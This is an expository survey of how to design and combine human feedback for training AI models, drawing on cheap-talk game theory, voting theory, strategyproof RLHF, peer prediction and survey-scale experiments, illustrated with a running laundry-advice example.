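In *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, a short article for a general audience, Kawamura's main practical argument for binary questions is that the answers need no adjustment for exaggeration. He points out that ratings on a five-star scale cluster at one and five stars, and that YouTube replaced its stars with like and dislike buttons. The clustering fits his model, but it would also appear if delighted and furious customers were more likely to write reviews, so it is weak evidence that reviewers exaggerate.

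Kawamura's model has no attackers, but its numbers allow a rough estimate of how much one could change the outcome with a single message. If one of six raters is an attacker who wants the dial as high as possible, that rater always sends the top message. With a yes-or-no question, this raises the expected setting by 0.25/6, or 0.042. On a continuous scale that the developer takes at face value, it raises the expected setting by 0.083, twice as much. If the developer already discounts for exaggeration, the top of the scale counts as only 0.76, and the increase is 0.044.

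A wider scale is easier to manipulate if the developer trusts it, but hardly easier if she reads it with suspicion. A suspicious developer, however, also counts an honest rater who truly prefers 0.95 as 0.76.

### Where two buttons fail

An individual bias can eliminate even the yes-or-no equilibrium. Kawamura shows that if everyone wants the dial set an amount b higher than the setting that would count as right for them, the equilibrium exists for n people only when b is at most 1/2 − 1/(4n). The limit is 0.25 for one person, as in Sobel and Crawford's model, and 0.458 for six. The answers lose most of their value well before that limit. With six people and a bias of 0.42, the boundary between no and yes moves down to 0.042, so about 96% say yes whatever the developer asks about the dial.

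The limit is higher for a group because the other members' influence on the setting can partly offset a person's bias. A bias of 0.3 would prevent one person alone from conveying anything. In a group of six, a person with that bias whose right setting is 0.05 wants the dial at 0.35. The other five pull the expected setting towards the middle, so even if he reported truthfully and the developer believed him, the dial would be at 0.425. That is too high for him, so he is willing to say no. An earlier paper, Kawamura's *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* (2007), describes how the two distortions can partly cancel in this way, and suggests that anonymity can help when bias is strong. A decision-maker who doesn't know who sent which message has to treat everyone alike, which reduces each person's influence and makes some of them more willing to tell the truth.

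Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, finds a worse problem when raters judge a shared fact instead of reporting their own tastes. Suppose a developer asks many users to approve or reject an update before she decides whether to release it. Each user has a noisy impression of its quality. Everyone wants a good update released and a bad one scrapped, but the developer would also release a mediocre one for the revenue, which the users don't want.

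A user's vote changes the outcome only if the other approvals fall just short of the number needed to persuade the developer. In a large group whose votes carry real information, a good update would get far more approvals than that. So if one user's vote tips the result, the update must be mediocre or bad, and the user should reject it whatever their own impression was. Since every user can reason this way, votes stop being informative. Chen proves that each message must convey almost no information when the group is large enough, and that the developer can't learn the full truth from any number of users. The developer could solve the problem by committing in advance to a suitable randomized voting rule.

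Chen's result differs from Kawamura's because the two involve different kinds of decision. In Kawamura's, every vote moves a dial slightly, so a voter doesn't have to imagine the rare case in which their vote is decisive. Training is more like Kawamura's dial when each rating adjusts the model slightly, and more like Chen's vote when a developer uses ratings to decide whether to release the model.

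Kawamura's argument also depends on each person having only one vote. With two buttons, someone with a strong view can't express its strength in a single press, but he can open nine more accounts and press ten times, which restores the choice of intensity that the two buttons removed. Kawamura also assumes that the decision-maker interprets the messages after she receives them, without committing to a decision rule in advance. This doesn't always hold in AI training, where code often applies a formula chosen beforehand, and a formula such as the median gives raters different incentives.

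### Comparisons that cost the sender something

Both models so far have a single dimension. When there are several, senders can compare them, and these comparisons can be credible even when statements about each dimension alone are not.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, study an expert who has private information about several issues. Suppose the dry cleaner advises on warnings for wool, silk, linen and other fabrics, with a separate dial for each, and wants every dial set too high by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, she can credibly say only whether the right setting for wool alone is above or below 0.3. If it is more than 0.25, she can say nothing credible about wool alone. But she can credibly rank the fabrics by how many warnings they need, however large her bias.

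This is because, with a ranking, the developer has a fixed set of settings to assign. With two fabrics and an even spread, the higher-ranked one gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. The expert wants both settings to be higher, but she can only choose which fabric gets which, so she does best by giving the higher setting to the fabric that needs it more.

A ranking of two fabrics conveys little about either. For N independent fabrics with an even spread, a full ranking explains (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the variance, which is 33% for two, 67% for five and 95% for forty. At a bias of 0.1, the credible statement about each fabric separately explains 63%, so ranking is better with five or more fabrics. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that with enough independent issues of the same kind, a full ranking reveals nearly everything the expert knows.

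The same argument applies to Kawamura's crowd. If each of n people ranks several dials by how high he wants them, his small weight shrinks every effect equally, so it doesn't change which dial he wants to put first. Eight dials are enough for honest rankings to explain more of the variance in each preference (78%) than a yes-or-no question on each dial does (75%). Eight dials can be ranked in 40,320 ways, while there are only 256 sets of yes-or-no answers. Richer feedback is therefore not always easier to manipulate, since the rankings here convey more and still leave no room for exaggeration.

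All of this assumes that a person cares about every dial equally. The jumper matters ten times as much to Ana as the poem, so she might give up an honest answer about poems to gain a little on wool. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that comparisons remain credible when these differences are small but often fail when they are large, as when a salesperson earns a higher commission on one product. For the same reason, having a rater choose between two chatbot answers stops them from inflating both, but it doesn't stop them from choosing one because it names a particular brand.

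If the developer knows exactly how a sender is slanted, she can correct for it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, give the example of a news network that gains from making either of two political scandals look serious, and gains four times as much from the first. Viewers who know this raise their estimate of the first scandal's seriousness only slightly when the network plays it up, but raise their estimate of the second's a lot when the network plays up that one. At the right discount, the network gains equally from both messages, so it has no reason to mislead. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an informative comparison like this exists for any known slant, as long as the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth.

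Wolitzky doubts that this last result is robust. A sender who gains equally from both messages is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a slight private liking for one message, unknown to the audience, could determine what she says. This objection is weaker when the sender's wishes depend on the facts, as the dry cleaner's do, because she then strictly prefers to rank the fabrics correctly.

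### When lying has a price

In cheap talk models, lying has no cost to the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost that grows with the size of the lie. This cost may come from audits and penalties, the effort of fabricating evidence, or a dislike of lying.

In Kartik's main example, the penalty for lying is k times the square of the distance between the truth and the claim. In the single-dial case, suppose the dry cleaner's bias is 0.25, just enough to make cheap talk useless. If k is 1, a lie of a given size hurts her as much as missing her preferred setting by the same distance. Kartik's equations then give an equilibrium in which the developer learns the exact setting whenever it is below about 0.66. She still inflates her claims. When the right setting is 0.5, she claims 0.74, and the developer expects this and works back to 0.5. If she had told the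 truth, the developer would have discounted that too and set the dial too low.

Above 0.66 the expert has no room left to inflate, so she always claims 1 and the developer can't tell these cases apart. The messages still explain about 96% of the variance, whereas without the cost they would explain none. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top remains at any finite cost in this setting, and that claims approach the truth as the cost rises. In the equilibria he studies, the expert can convey some information as long as her bias is below k + 1/4.

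A written critique could make lying harder, since inventing a plausible fault takes more work than pressing a button, but this advantage is shrinking because a language model can write a false critique in seconds. Checking critiques is likely to matter more than the effort of writing them. Kartik also considers messages that senders can freely withhold but can't easily falsify. If the expert always wants a higher setting, the developer can treat silence as a sign that the right setting is 0. An expert who knows that wool needs a higher setting will then want to prove it, and as lying becomes very hard, the equilibrium approaches full disclosure.

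This favours text feedback when a rater's reasons are facts that someone can look up. A developer who checks critiques before training on them can confirm that chlorine bleach dissolves wool and throw out a critique that invents a hazard. She can't look up whether good advice about the jumper is worth 10 or 100 to Ana, so that part of the critique is still cheap talk, however well Ana explains it.

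## Voting theory, payments and strategic raters

A developer usually writes the code that combines feedback before any of it arrives, so raters who understand the code can tailor their answers to it. But choosing the rule in advance also lets the developer look for one under which raters never gain by lying.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. A cheap-talk equilibrium meets a weaker condition, in which honesty only has to be a rater's best choice given what he expects of the others. Kawamura's yes-or-no question, for example, isn't strategyproof. If the rater who prefers 0.52 learned that the other five had all said yes, he would say no to lower the setting from 0.75 to 0.67.

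### Why one-bit answers don't prevent lying

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, since a voter who backs the option she likes less can only help it win. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings when people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Every such rule either is a dictatorship, which always follows one fixed voter, or sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude from this in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to manipulate it.

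The theorem still applies when raters send something other than rankings. Suppose they wrote critiques, and each rater always had one critique that served her best whatever the others wrote. The developer could then ask for her ranking and submit that critique for her. This procedure would be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the theorem it would have to be a dictatorship.

Ordinary reward models can also be manipulated, since they can act as a Borda count of wins. Suppose five raters compare three answers about the wool jumper, one recommending a dry cleaner, one detergent and one bleach. Each rater compares every pair once. All five know that bleach would ruin the jumper. Three prefer the dry cleaner to detergent, and the other two prefer detergent.

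| | Dry cleaner | Detergent | Bleach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins if everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Wins if the two detergent fans choose bleach over the dry cleaner | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The two raters who prefer detergent make it win by each falsely choosing bleach over the dry cleaner once. No single comparison lets them express how strongly they prefer detergent, but a false win for bleach has much the same effect as a 0 on a grading scale. It also trains the reward model to score bleach as sometimes better than a dry cleaner.

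People don't always manipulate a vote when they have the chance. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran laboratory elections under the Borda count and found surprisingly little manipulation, even by people who knew they had better information than others about the group's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when participants also saw how the others had voted. Hiding raters' choices from one another may therefore help, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that developers often can't guarantee that raters won't learn this information, just as they often can't guarantee computer security by keeping a system's design secret.

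### Averages and medians

Conitzer and colleagues give the median, or middle grade, as a simple example of a rule that removes the reason to exaggerate. Three raters grade an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average of their honest grades is 5. If she gives it a 0 instead, the average drops to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wants. The median is 6 whatever she reports.

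The median is strategyproof for any odd number of raters, as long as each rater only wants the result to be as close as possible to her ideal grade. With an even number, the developer has to pick one of the two middle grades by a fixed rule, such as always taking the lower, because averaging them would let a rater gain by exaggerating. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when raters can rank the outcomes in any order. Here, a rater whose ideal grade is 3 can't prefer a result of 9 to a result of 5.

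With the median, no rater gains by lying, whether the scale has eleven grades or a thousand. But the median also discards much of what a finer scale records, including how far a minority's grades are from the majority's, whether the minority is exaggerating or right. Suppose five raters grade an answer that recommends bleach for wool. The two who know about wool give it a 0, and the others give it a 6. The average is 3.6, but the median is 6, and it would still be 6 if the two experts had given the answer a 5.

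Kawamura's dial allows a rough measure of this loss. If five raters answer honestly on a continuous scale, the median's squared error against their average preference is 57% of the error from asking nobody. Averaging the answers to his yes-or-no question reduces the error to 25% of that baseline. The comparison gives the yes-or-no question an advantage, because the developer must know how preferences are distributed to count a yes as 0.75, but she can take the median without knowing this.

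The median also doesn't protect against extra accounts. If the rater who prefers 3 opens two more accounts and gives her honest grade from all three, the five grades are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median is 3, as she wanted. Voting theorists call resistance to this false-name-proofness, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that it matters for votes held over the internet.

Laboratory evidence supports the theory better for averages than for medians. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), people proposed how to divide a fixed budget between several projects. When the group's result was the average of the proposals and the best strategy was easy to see, people made the extreme proposals that theory predicts. Theory also predicts that people will often be honest under a version of the median adapted to budgets, but the results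 for that rule were mixed.

### Clicks that add up to a full report

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to raters who only choose between pairs of answers. Each of k raters compares the same number of fixed pairs. Every answer has known features, such as its length or the number of warnings it gives, and its value to a rater is the sum of these features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across raters, while a strategic rater wants the model that is best for her.

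An honest rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic rater picks a false set of weights and answers as someone with those weights would. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that answering strategically can benefit the rater, using a two-rater example that can be applied to Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana cares only about laundry advice, Ben cares only about poems, and the developer can train either of two versions. The balanced version scores 1/2 on both skills, and the specialized version scores 3/4 on laundry and 0 on poems.

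| | Balanced version | Specialist version |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Ana | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ana if she claims to hate good poems | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with Ana's false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Ana doesn't mind good poems, but she gets the specialist version by falsely giving them a weight of −1. This manipulation works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises the average value under cautious estimates of each rater's weights. A similar false report works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the value to the worst-off rater.

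Ana can do this with only two buttons. She is indifferent between two poems that differ by one point in quality, so if she answers honestly, she picks each one half the time. To claim a weight of −1, she picks the worse poem 73 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a one-point preference for the worse poem. A hundred such comparisons can carry up to 100 bits. Even though each click only chooses between two options, a rater can use many of them to misreport both what she likes and how strongly she likes it.

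In the worst case, a single rater can do severe damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with an example, described here for eleven raters. Ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of a brand. One version of the model is accurate and never mentions the brand. The other is never accurate, scores 0.01 on brand mentions and is full of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to love exclamation marks with a weight of 10, the maximum the method allows. This raises the inaccurate version's reported total to 9.9995, above the accurate version's 9.9990, so the inaccurate version is chosen. The true total falls from about 10 to 0.01.

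The eleventh rater succeeds because she claims ten times the strength that anyone else reports. If the developer scaled every rater's weights to the same overall size, this lie would fail, but Ana's would still work. Her false weights would shrink to about 0.71 and −0.71, and the specialist version would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

### What strategyproofness can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible average value. This holds even when everyone is honest, and more data doesn't help.

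Suppose ten raters each have a favourite version of the model, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise version at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, and each favourite has a total of 1. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either follow one rater, which gives a total of 1, or limit itself to two possible versions, which might be worthless to everybody. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this bound on total value to rules that use chance.

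If no version has a negative value, no general proof could make the bound worse than 1/k, because the developer could pick one of the k raters at random and train only on her feedback. This method is strategyproof, and each rater has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite version, which is worth at least as much to her as any compromise. But it ignores everyone else's feedback.

With a thousand raters, the theorem allows for a loss of 99.9% of the achievable value. This worst case depends on raters having favourites that nobody else wants while nearly agreeing on a second choice. The theorem doesn't show that strategyproof training would usually lose this much, or that an ordinary method would lose less if its raters lied.

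### Taking the median of preferences

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues make an assumption about which models the developer can train. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from her own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights she reported.
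3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, for every combination of weights in those regions.
4. Choose the model whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The assumption is that the developer can set each feature independently of the others. If she could increase warnings without making answers longer, and improve laundry advice without harming poems, she would need only the sign of each median weight to decide whether to push that feature as high or as low as it could go. With perfect estimates, the method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign, and reversing the sign can only push the feature in the direction the rater dislikes.

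This removes the reason to lie largely by ignoring how strongly people feel. It also rules out the trade-offs that gave Ana a reason to lie. If the developer has to choose between the balanced and specialist versions, even the median can be manipulated. Suppose three raters have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.7 on laundry, and 0.4, 1 and 0 on poems. The medians are 0.7 and 0.4, so the balanced version wins by 0.55 to 0.525. The first rater slightly prefers the specialist version (0.75 to 0.70). If she claims not to care about poems, the median weight on poems drops to 0 and the specialist version wins.

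With limited data the method is only approximately strategyproof, even under the assumption. The developer may misread the sign of a weak preference, so a rater may gain by exaggerating it to make sure the sign is clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying is at most proportional to

κ √(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when the rater's questions say little about some of the models the developer might train. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Under this rule, then, giving raters more opportunities to express themselves leaves them with less to gain from lying.

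Their bound on how far the model falls short of the best one has two parts. One comes from using the median instead of the average and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The other comes from estimation error and is proportional to k√(d/n), so keeping it constant when going from 10 to 100 raters requires a hundred times as many comparisons from each rater. This is hard to achieve when many people each give a little feedback.

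The first part also needs a condition that the proof omits. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight, which is true if preferences are symmetric but not in general. Suppose 30 of 100 raters want more warnings, with a weight of 10, and 70 want fewer, with a weight of −1. The average weight is 2.3 but the median is −1, so the method would remove warnings that are worth having overall. Adding more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

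### When only the ends of the scale matter

Some developers may use ratings to choose between finished models, for instance by adding up everyone's grades and releasing the version with the highest total. Adding up grades in this way is called range voting or evaluative voting. Núñez and Laslier study whether it is useful to let strategic voters express nuanced opinions, or whether they will always overstate them, in *Preference Intensity Representation*.

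Suppose a rater values three versions at 10, 4 and 0, and can grade each from 0 to 10. In a large electorate, her grades matter only if two versions are almost tied. Each extra point for the middle version makes it slightly more likely to beat the worst one, a gain of 4 for her, and slightly more likely to beat the best one, a loss of 6. If the two ties are equally likely, every point is a net loss, so she gives the middle version 0. If a tie with the worst version is twice as likely as a tie with the best, every point is a net gain, so she gives it 10. Whatever the odds, she can do at least as well with a 0 or a 10 as with her honest grade of 4.

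Núñez and Laslier prove that in large elections, scoring each option from 0 to 10 has the same equilibrium outcomes as simply approving or disapproving of each one. Adding the middle grades makes the vote neither more informative nor easier to manipulate. More generally, they show that the equilibrium outcomes in these elections depend on the set of ballots that no mixture of other ballots can reproduce. Extending everyone's scale to run from 0 to 20 changes nothing, because it only doubles the scores on those ballots. But letting people approve of several options when they could previously name only one can change the outcome, because no mixture of the old ballots gives full support to two options at once.

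Their result doesn't hold for small groups. They give an example with seven voters and grades from 0 to 2, in which two voters do best by giving an option the middle grade because they don't know how a third will vote. The result is also about choosing a single winner, whereas each rating used in training can shift a model a little.

Real voters are also less extreme than the theory predicts. *Yes, grading scales matter!* (Baujard, Lebon and Igersheim) reports that more voters refrain from using extreme grades when the scale is longer. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) uses an experiment run alongside the 2017 French presidential election. The grades didn't decide who became president, so participants had little to gain from exaggerating. Raters who know that their grades will shape a product may behave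 differently.

### Charging raters for their influence

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that use money. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule chooses the option with the highest reported total value and charges each person for the loss her report causes everyone else.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's values are in dollars. Ana's lie about poems replaces the balanced version with the specialist, so she gains $0.25 but has to pay $0.50, the amount Ben loses. If she is honest, she pays nothing, because Ben alone would also have chosen the balanced version. With these payments, honesty is her best choice whatever Ben reports, and the developer can use how strongly people feel.

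Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several attempts to adapt such payments to RLHF, but argue that payments are often impractical. The developer would have to charge people for giving feedback, and work out which model she would have trained without each person's feedback. The method also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Developers more often pay raters than charge them. A flat fee per rating gives raters no reason to take care, and nobody can check an opinion directly. Peer prediction instead pays a rater according to how well her report predicts what another rater will say about the same item.

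Suppose two raters check the same answer for errors. If one finds an error, there is an 80% chance that the other does too, and if one finds none, there is a 30% chance that the other finds one. The developer knows these figures. She turns the first rater's report into a prediction and pays her according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the second rater's actual report. If the first rater finds an error and reports it, her expected score is

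0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

If she reports no error, it is 0.8 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.7 = −1.03. She does better by reporting honestly, provided that the other rater is honest too.

For text, the developer would need to know how likely every possible critique is given every other critique, which nobody could estimate from past data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to estimate these probabilities. They give the model one person's review and measure how much probability it assigns to another person's review of the same item. Beforehand, a language model rewrites both reviews in a standard format, so that reviewers don't earn points merely for having similar styles. In a second version, they also give the model a summary of the item, so a reviewer gains little by repeating what the summary contains.

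Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the language model's predictions are accurate enough. They tested the scoring on reviews of restaurants and of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Deleting every other sentence of the reviews lowered their average score, as did replacing each review with one of a different item. The text-based scoring detected the replacements much more clearly than a similar method that used only numerical ratings. Because a language model can capture some of how one critique relates to another, this method makes careless reports easier to detect in written reviews than in numerical ratings.

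They also replaced human reviews of papers with AI-written ones, which lowered the average score by 10.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4. But individual scores varied widely. The differences roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that GPT-4's review would outscore the human one about 44% of the time. Giving the scoring model the paper's abstract reduces that to about 36%. Both models date from 2023, and a rater who used a current model would probably be harder to catch.

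Peer prediction is a better defence against laziness than against strategic raters. In Lu and colleagues' model, a reviewer cares only about the payment and the effort, not about the review's consequences. If the developer paid a dollar per point in the error-checking example, lying would cost the first rater about 53 cents on average, and she would still lie if changing the model was worth more than that to her. The payment works like Kartik's cost of lying, which makes communication more informative but doesn't remove the reason to distort it.

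Paying raters for how well their reports predict other raters' reports creates two further problems. First, raters might all settle on superficial remarks, which predict one another well. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work on peer grading that found such an equilibrium, so the second version of their method discounts the summary. Second, if only one rater knows that chlorine bleach dissolves wool, pointing it out doesn't help predict what the others will write, so the payment gives her no reason to look it up. Lu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't studied more sophisticated or malicious strategies.

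### Combining written opinions

Conitzer and colleagues propose a way to use raters' written comments without paying for them. A language model reads a rater's comments, along with some facts about the rater, and converts them into a numerical rating for each answer. A second model learns to predict ratings from those facts alone. The developer can then simulate the ratings of a representative group of people and combine them with a rule she chooses openly.

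If the developer averages ratings taken directly from the comments, a rater can lower the result by exaggerating a complaint, just as she could by giving a false 0. If the developer uses the median instead, exaggerating on a single scale gains the rater nothing. But converting comments into ratings creates new ways to misreport. A rater might learn which phrases the language model treats as strong disapproval, or lie about her age or occupation to change how the second model predicts the views of a whole group. Conitzer and colleagues propose this method but don't test how people would respond to it.

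A system could also skip the ratings and merge everyone's comments into one statement or set of instructions. Many statements are possible, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies if people may rank them in any order. Unless the system always follows one person or can produce only two statements, someone will sometimes be able to get a statement they prefer by misrepresenting their views. The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise, how much people could gain from them, or how easily an ordinary participant could spot one.

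## Survey experiments on answer scales and open questions

Most survey respondents have little to gain from lying, because their answers rarely change anything for them, so survey experiments can show how much people convey through a format when they have little reason to answer strategically. The earlier figures for rounding were based on the assumption that honest raters know exactly what they think and always pick the nearest available answer, so a longer scale could only help. Real respondents sometimes guess or hurry, and they interpret the same scale differently.

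### Rating one restaurant on eleven scales

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person gave it an overall mark from 0 to 100. They then rated five aspects of the service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on scales of every length from 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

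| Points on the scale | Correlation between first and second ratings | Correlation with the same person's ratings on all scales | "Allowed you to express your feelings" (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 79 |

Squaring each scale's correlation with the combined score from all the scales gives a rough measure of how much of a person's opinion that scale captured. The two-point scale captured 76%, three points 81%, four points 85%, five points 90% and seven points 94%. The two-point figure is close to the 75% that rounding predicts, but this is partly luck, since the ratings weren't spread evenly and the combined score included the two-point ratings. The three- and four-point scales captured less than the 89% and 94% that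 rounding alone would allow.

The shortest scales did worst largely because they have too few options to show how much opinions differ. On a two-point scale, a diner who would give the service 55 out of 100 and one who would give it 95 may both have to circle the higher number. If the first diner feels slightly less generous a week later, her answer drops to the lower number, which is the largest change the scale allows.

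Little improved when scales had more than about seven points. The 101-point scale had a significantly lower correlation between first and second ratings than the eight- and nine-point scales, and people found it the slowest and hardest to use.

Preston and Colman conclude that scales with two to four points were clearly the least reliable and valid, but their evidence on validity is weaker than that suggests. When they correlated the sum of each person's ratings of the five aspects with the overall mark, the correlations ranged only from 0.82 to 0.89, and no two scales differed significantly. Adding up ratings recovers some of the detail that each one loses, since five two-point ratings give a total with six possible values. A reward model that learns from many thumbs-up ratings of similar answers can benefit in the same way.

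### Habits that look like opinions

A much larger set of experiments favoured shorter scales. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009) analysed four experiments from the 2006–07 round of the European Social Survey, with more than 45,000 respondents in 23 countries. People said how far they agreed with statements about immigration, their own lives and their openness to the future. The experiments used a split-ballot design: three randomly chosen groups each answered a different version of the same questions. Everyone had answered questions on the same subjects about an hour earlier.

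Because people answered in more than one format, Revilla and colleagues could estimate three sources of difference between their answers:

- opinions about the subject
- habits in using a particular scale, such as avoiding its ends, which affect all of a person's answers on that scale
- random error

Reliability is the share of the variance that doesn't come from random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variance that comes from opinions rather than habits. Multiplying them gives a measure's quality, the share of all the variance that reflects opinions.

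| Points on the scale | Reliability | Validity | Quality | Share due to habits | Share due to random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.533 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 11 | 0.709 | 0.531 | 0.383 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The quality figures are averages over many questions, so they differ slightly from the product of the two averages beside them. The last two columns are calculated from the reliability and validity figures. Random error barely changes with the length of the scale, but habits account for almost twice as much of the variance with seven points as with five. Even with five points, 47% of the variance in answers does not come from opinions, far more than the 4% expected from rounding.

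Habits can also make unrelated opinions appear correlated. Revilla and colleagues consider two opinions with a true correlation of 0.4. On the five-point scale, the answers would correlate at 0.39, close to the true value only because the effects of error and habit happen to cancel out. On the seven-point scale, the correlation would be 0.48, of which 0.32 would come from habits.

The experiments changed the labels as well as the number of options. Every option on the five-point scales had a label, such as "agree strongly", but the longer scales had labels only at the ends. Using an earlier estimate of how labels affect answers, Revilla and colleagues calculate that a fully labelled seven-point scale would have a quality of 0.42, still well below 0.53. They acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about the effect of labels. Their data therefore support the narrower claim that five labelled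 options work better for agree-disagree questions than seven or eleven with labels only at the ends.

### How many options are enough

The two studies' findings conflict less than their recommendations. Preston and Colman found no significant difference between five-point and seven-point scales on any of their statistical measures of quality, and Revilla and colleagues tested no scale shorter than five points. Both studies found that reliability changed little between five and eleven points.

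Preston and Colman's measures also couldn't separate people's answering habits from their opinions. A diner who likes to circle high numbers will probably do so again two weeks later and give a high overall mark too, which makes the scale look both more reliable and more valid. The type of question differed as well, since people rated service from "very poor" to "very good" instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

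In simulations, a longer scale can carry more detail and still give worse answers. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, gave each simulated respondent a true opinion, added random error and recorded which step of the scale the result fell on. When the error stayed the same, adding steps helped up to somewhere between five and ten, then made almost no difference. When the error grew with the number of steps, the best number was seven, five or four, depending on how fast the error grew.

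Sun and colleagues chose those growth rates, so the simulations can't show which one applies to real people. Revilla and colleagues' results also suggest that longer scales increase the effect of habits more than they increase random error. Longer scales sometimes do better in practice. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues in which people reported their feelings six times a day for two weeks, either on a seven-point scale or on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider answers correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems.

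A scale with five to seven labelled steps seems a reasonable starting point for a developer collecting grades. Whether more steps would help depends on the raters and the question. The developer could test this by having some raters grade the same answers twice, using a different format each time.

### Agreeing by default

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and explain it by politeness, deference to the person who wrote the statement, or a wish to save effort. People with opposite views can also give the same answer to an agree-disagree question. Revilla and colleagues point out that someone who thinks immigration is extremely bad for the economy may disagree with the statement that it is "bad" because the statement is too mild, while someone who thinks immigration is good for the economy would disagree as well.

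Both problems can affect yes-or-no ratings of AI answers. A hurried rater who says yes by default to "Is every step safe for wool?" approves an answer that recommends bleach. If the question is "Would any step damage wool?", the same habit leads him to reject it. The developer could give each version to half of the raters, which would roughly cancel the habit's effect across the group but leave many individual ratings wrong.

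She could also ask how much the advice would damage the jumper, with options from "no damage" to "ruins it". Revilla and colleagues cite work by Saris and others that found questions asking directly for an opinion had about 20% higher quality than agree-disagree questions.

### What a list suggests and what it leaves out

Rating scales record how strongly people hold a view, but not why. To learn their reasons, a researcher can offer a list to choose from (a closed question) or leave a blank space (an open one). In the 1970s, the American sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave open and closed versions of the same questions to comparable national samples. They report in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* that, when asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave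 an answer of that kind without one.

The difference doesn't show which version was more accurate. The list may have suggested an attractive answer, or people may have valued independent thinking without it coming to mind first.

Offering a list of answers can also make people less likely to give answers that aren't on it. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy and only 8% named an issue that wasn't on the list. When there was no list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

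The people who heard the list were free to name something else, but few did. In their 2010 review *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser describe this as a general tendency, so adding an "other" option doesn't make up for an incomplete list. They find that when a list covers the common answers, those answers usually rank in a similar order on open and closed questions.

Open questions take longer to answer than closed ones, and someone has to sort the answers into categories before counting them. Krosnick and Presser recommend open questions for testing knowledge because people can't guess from a list, although more people say they don't know.

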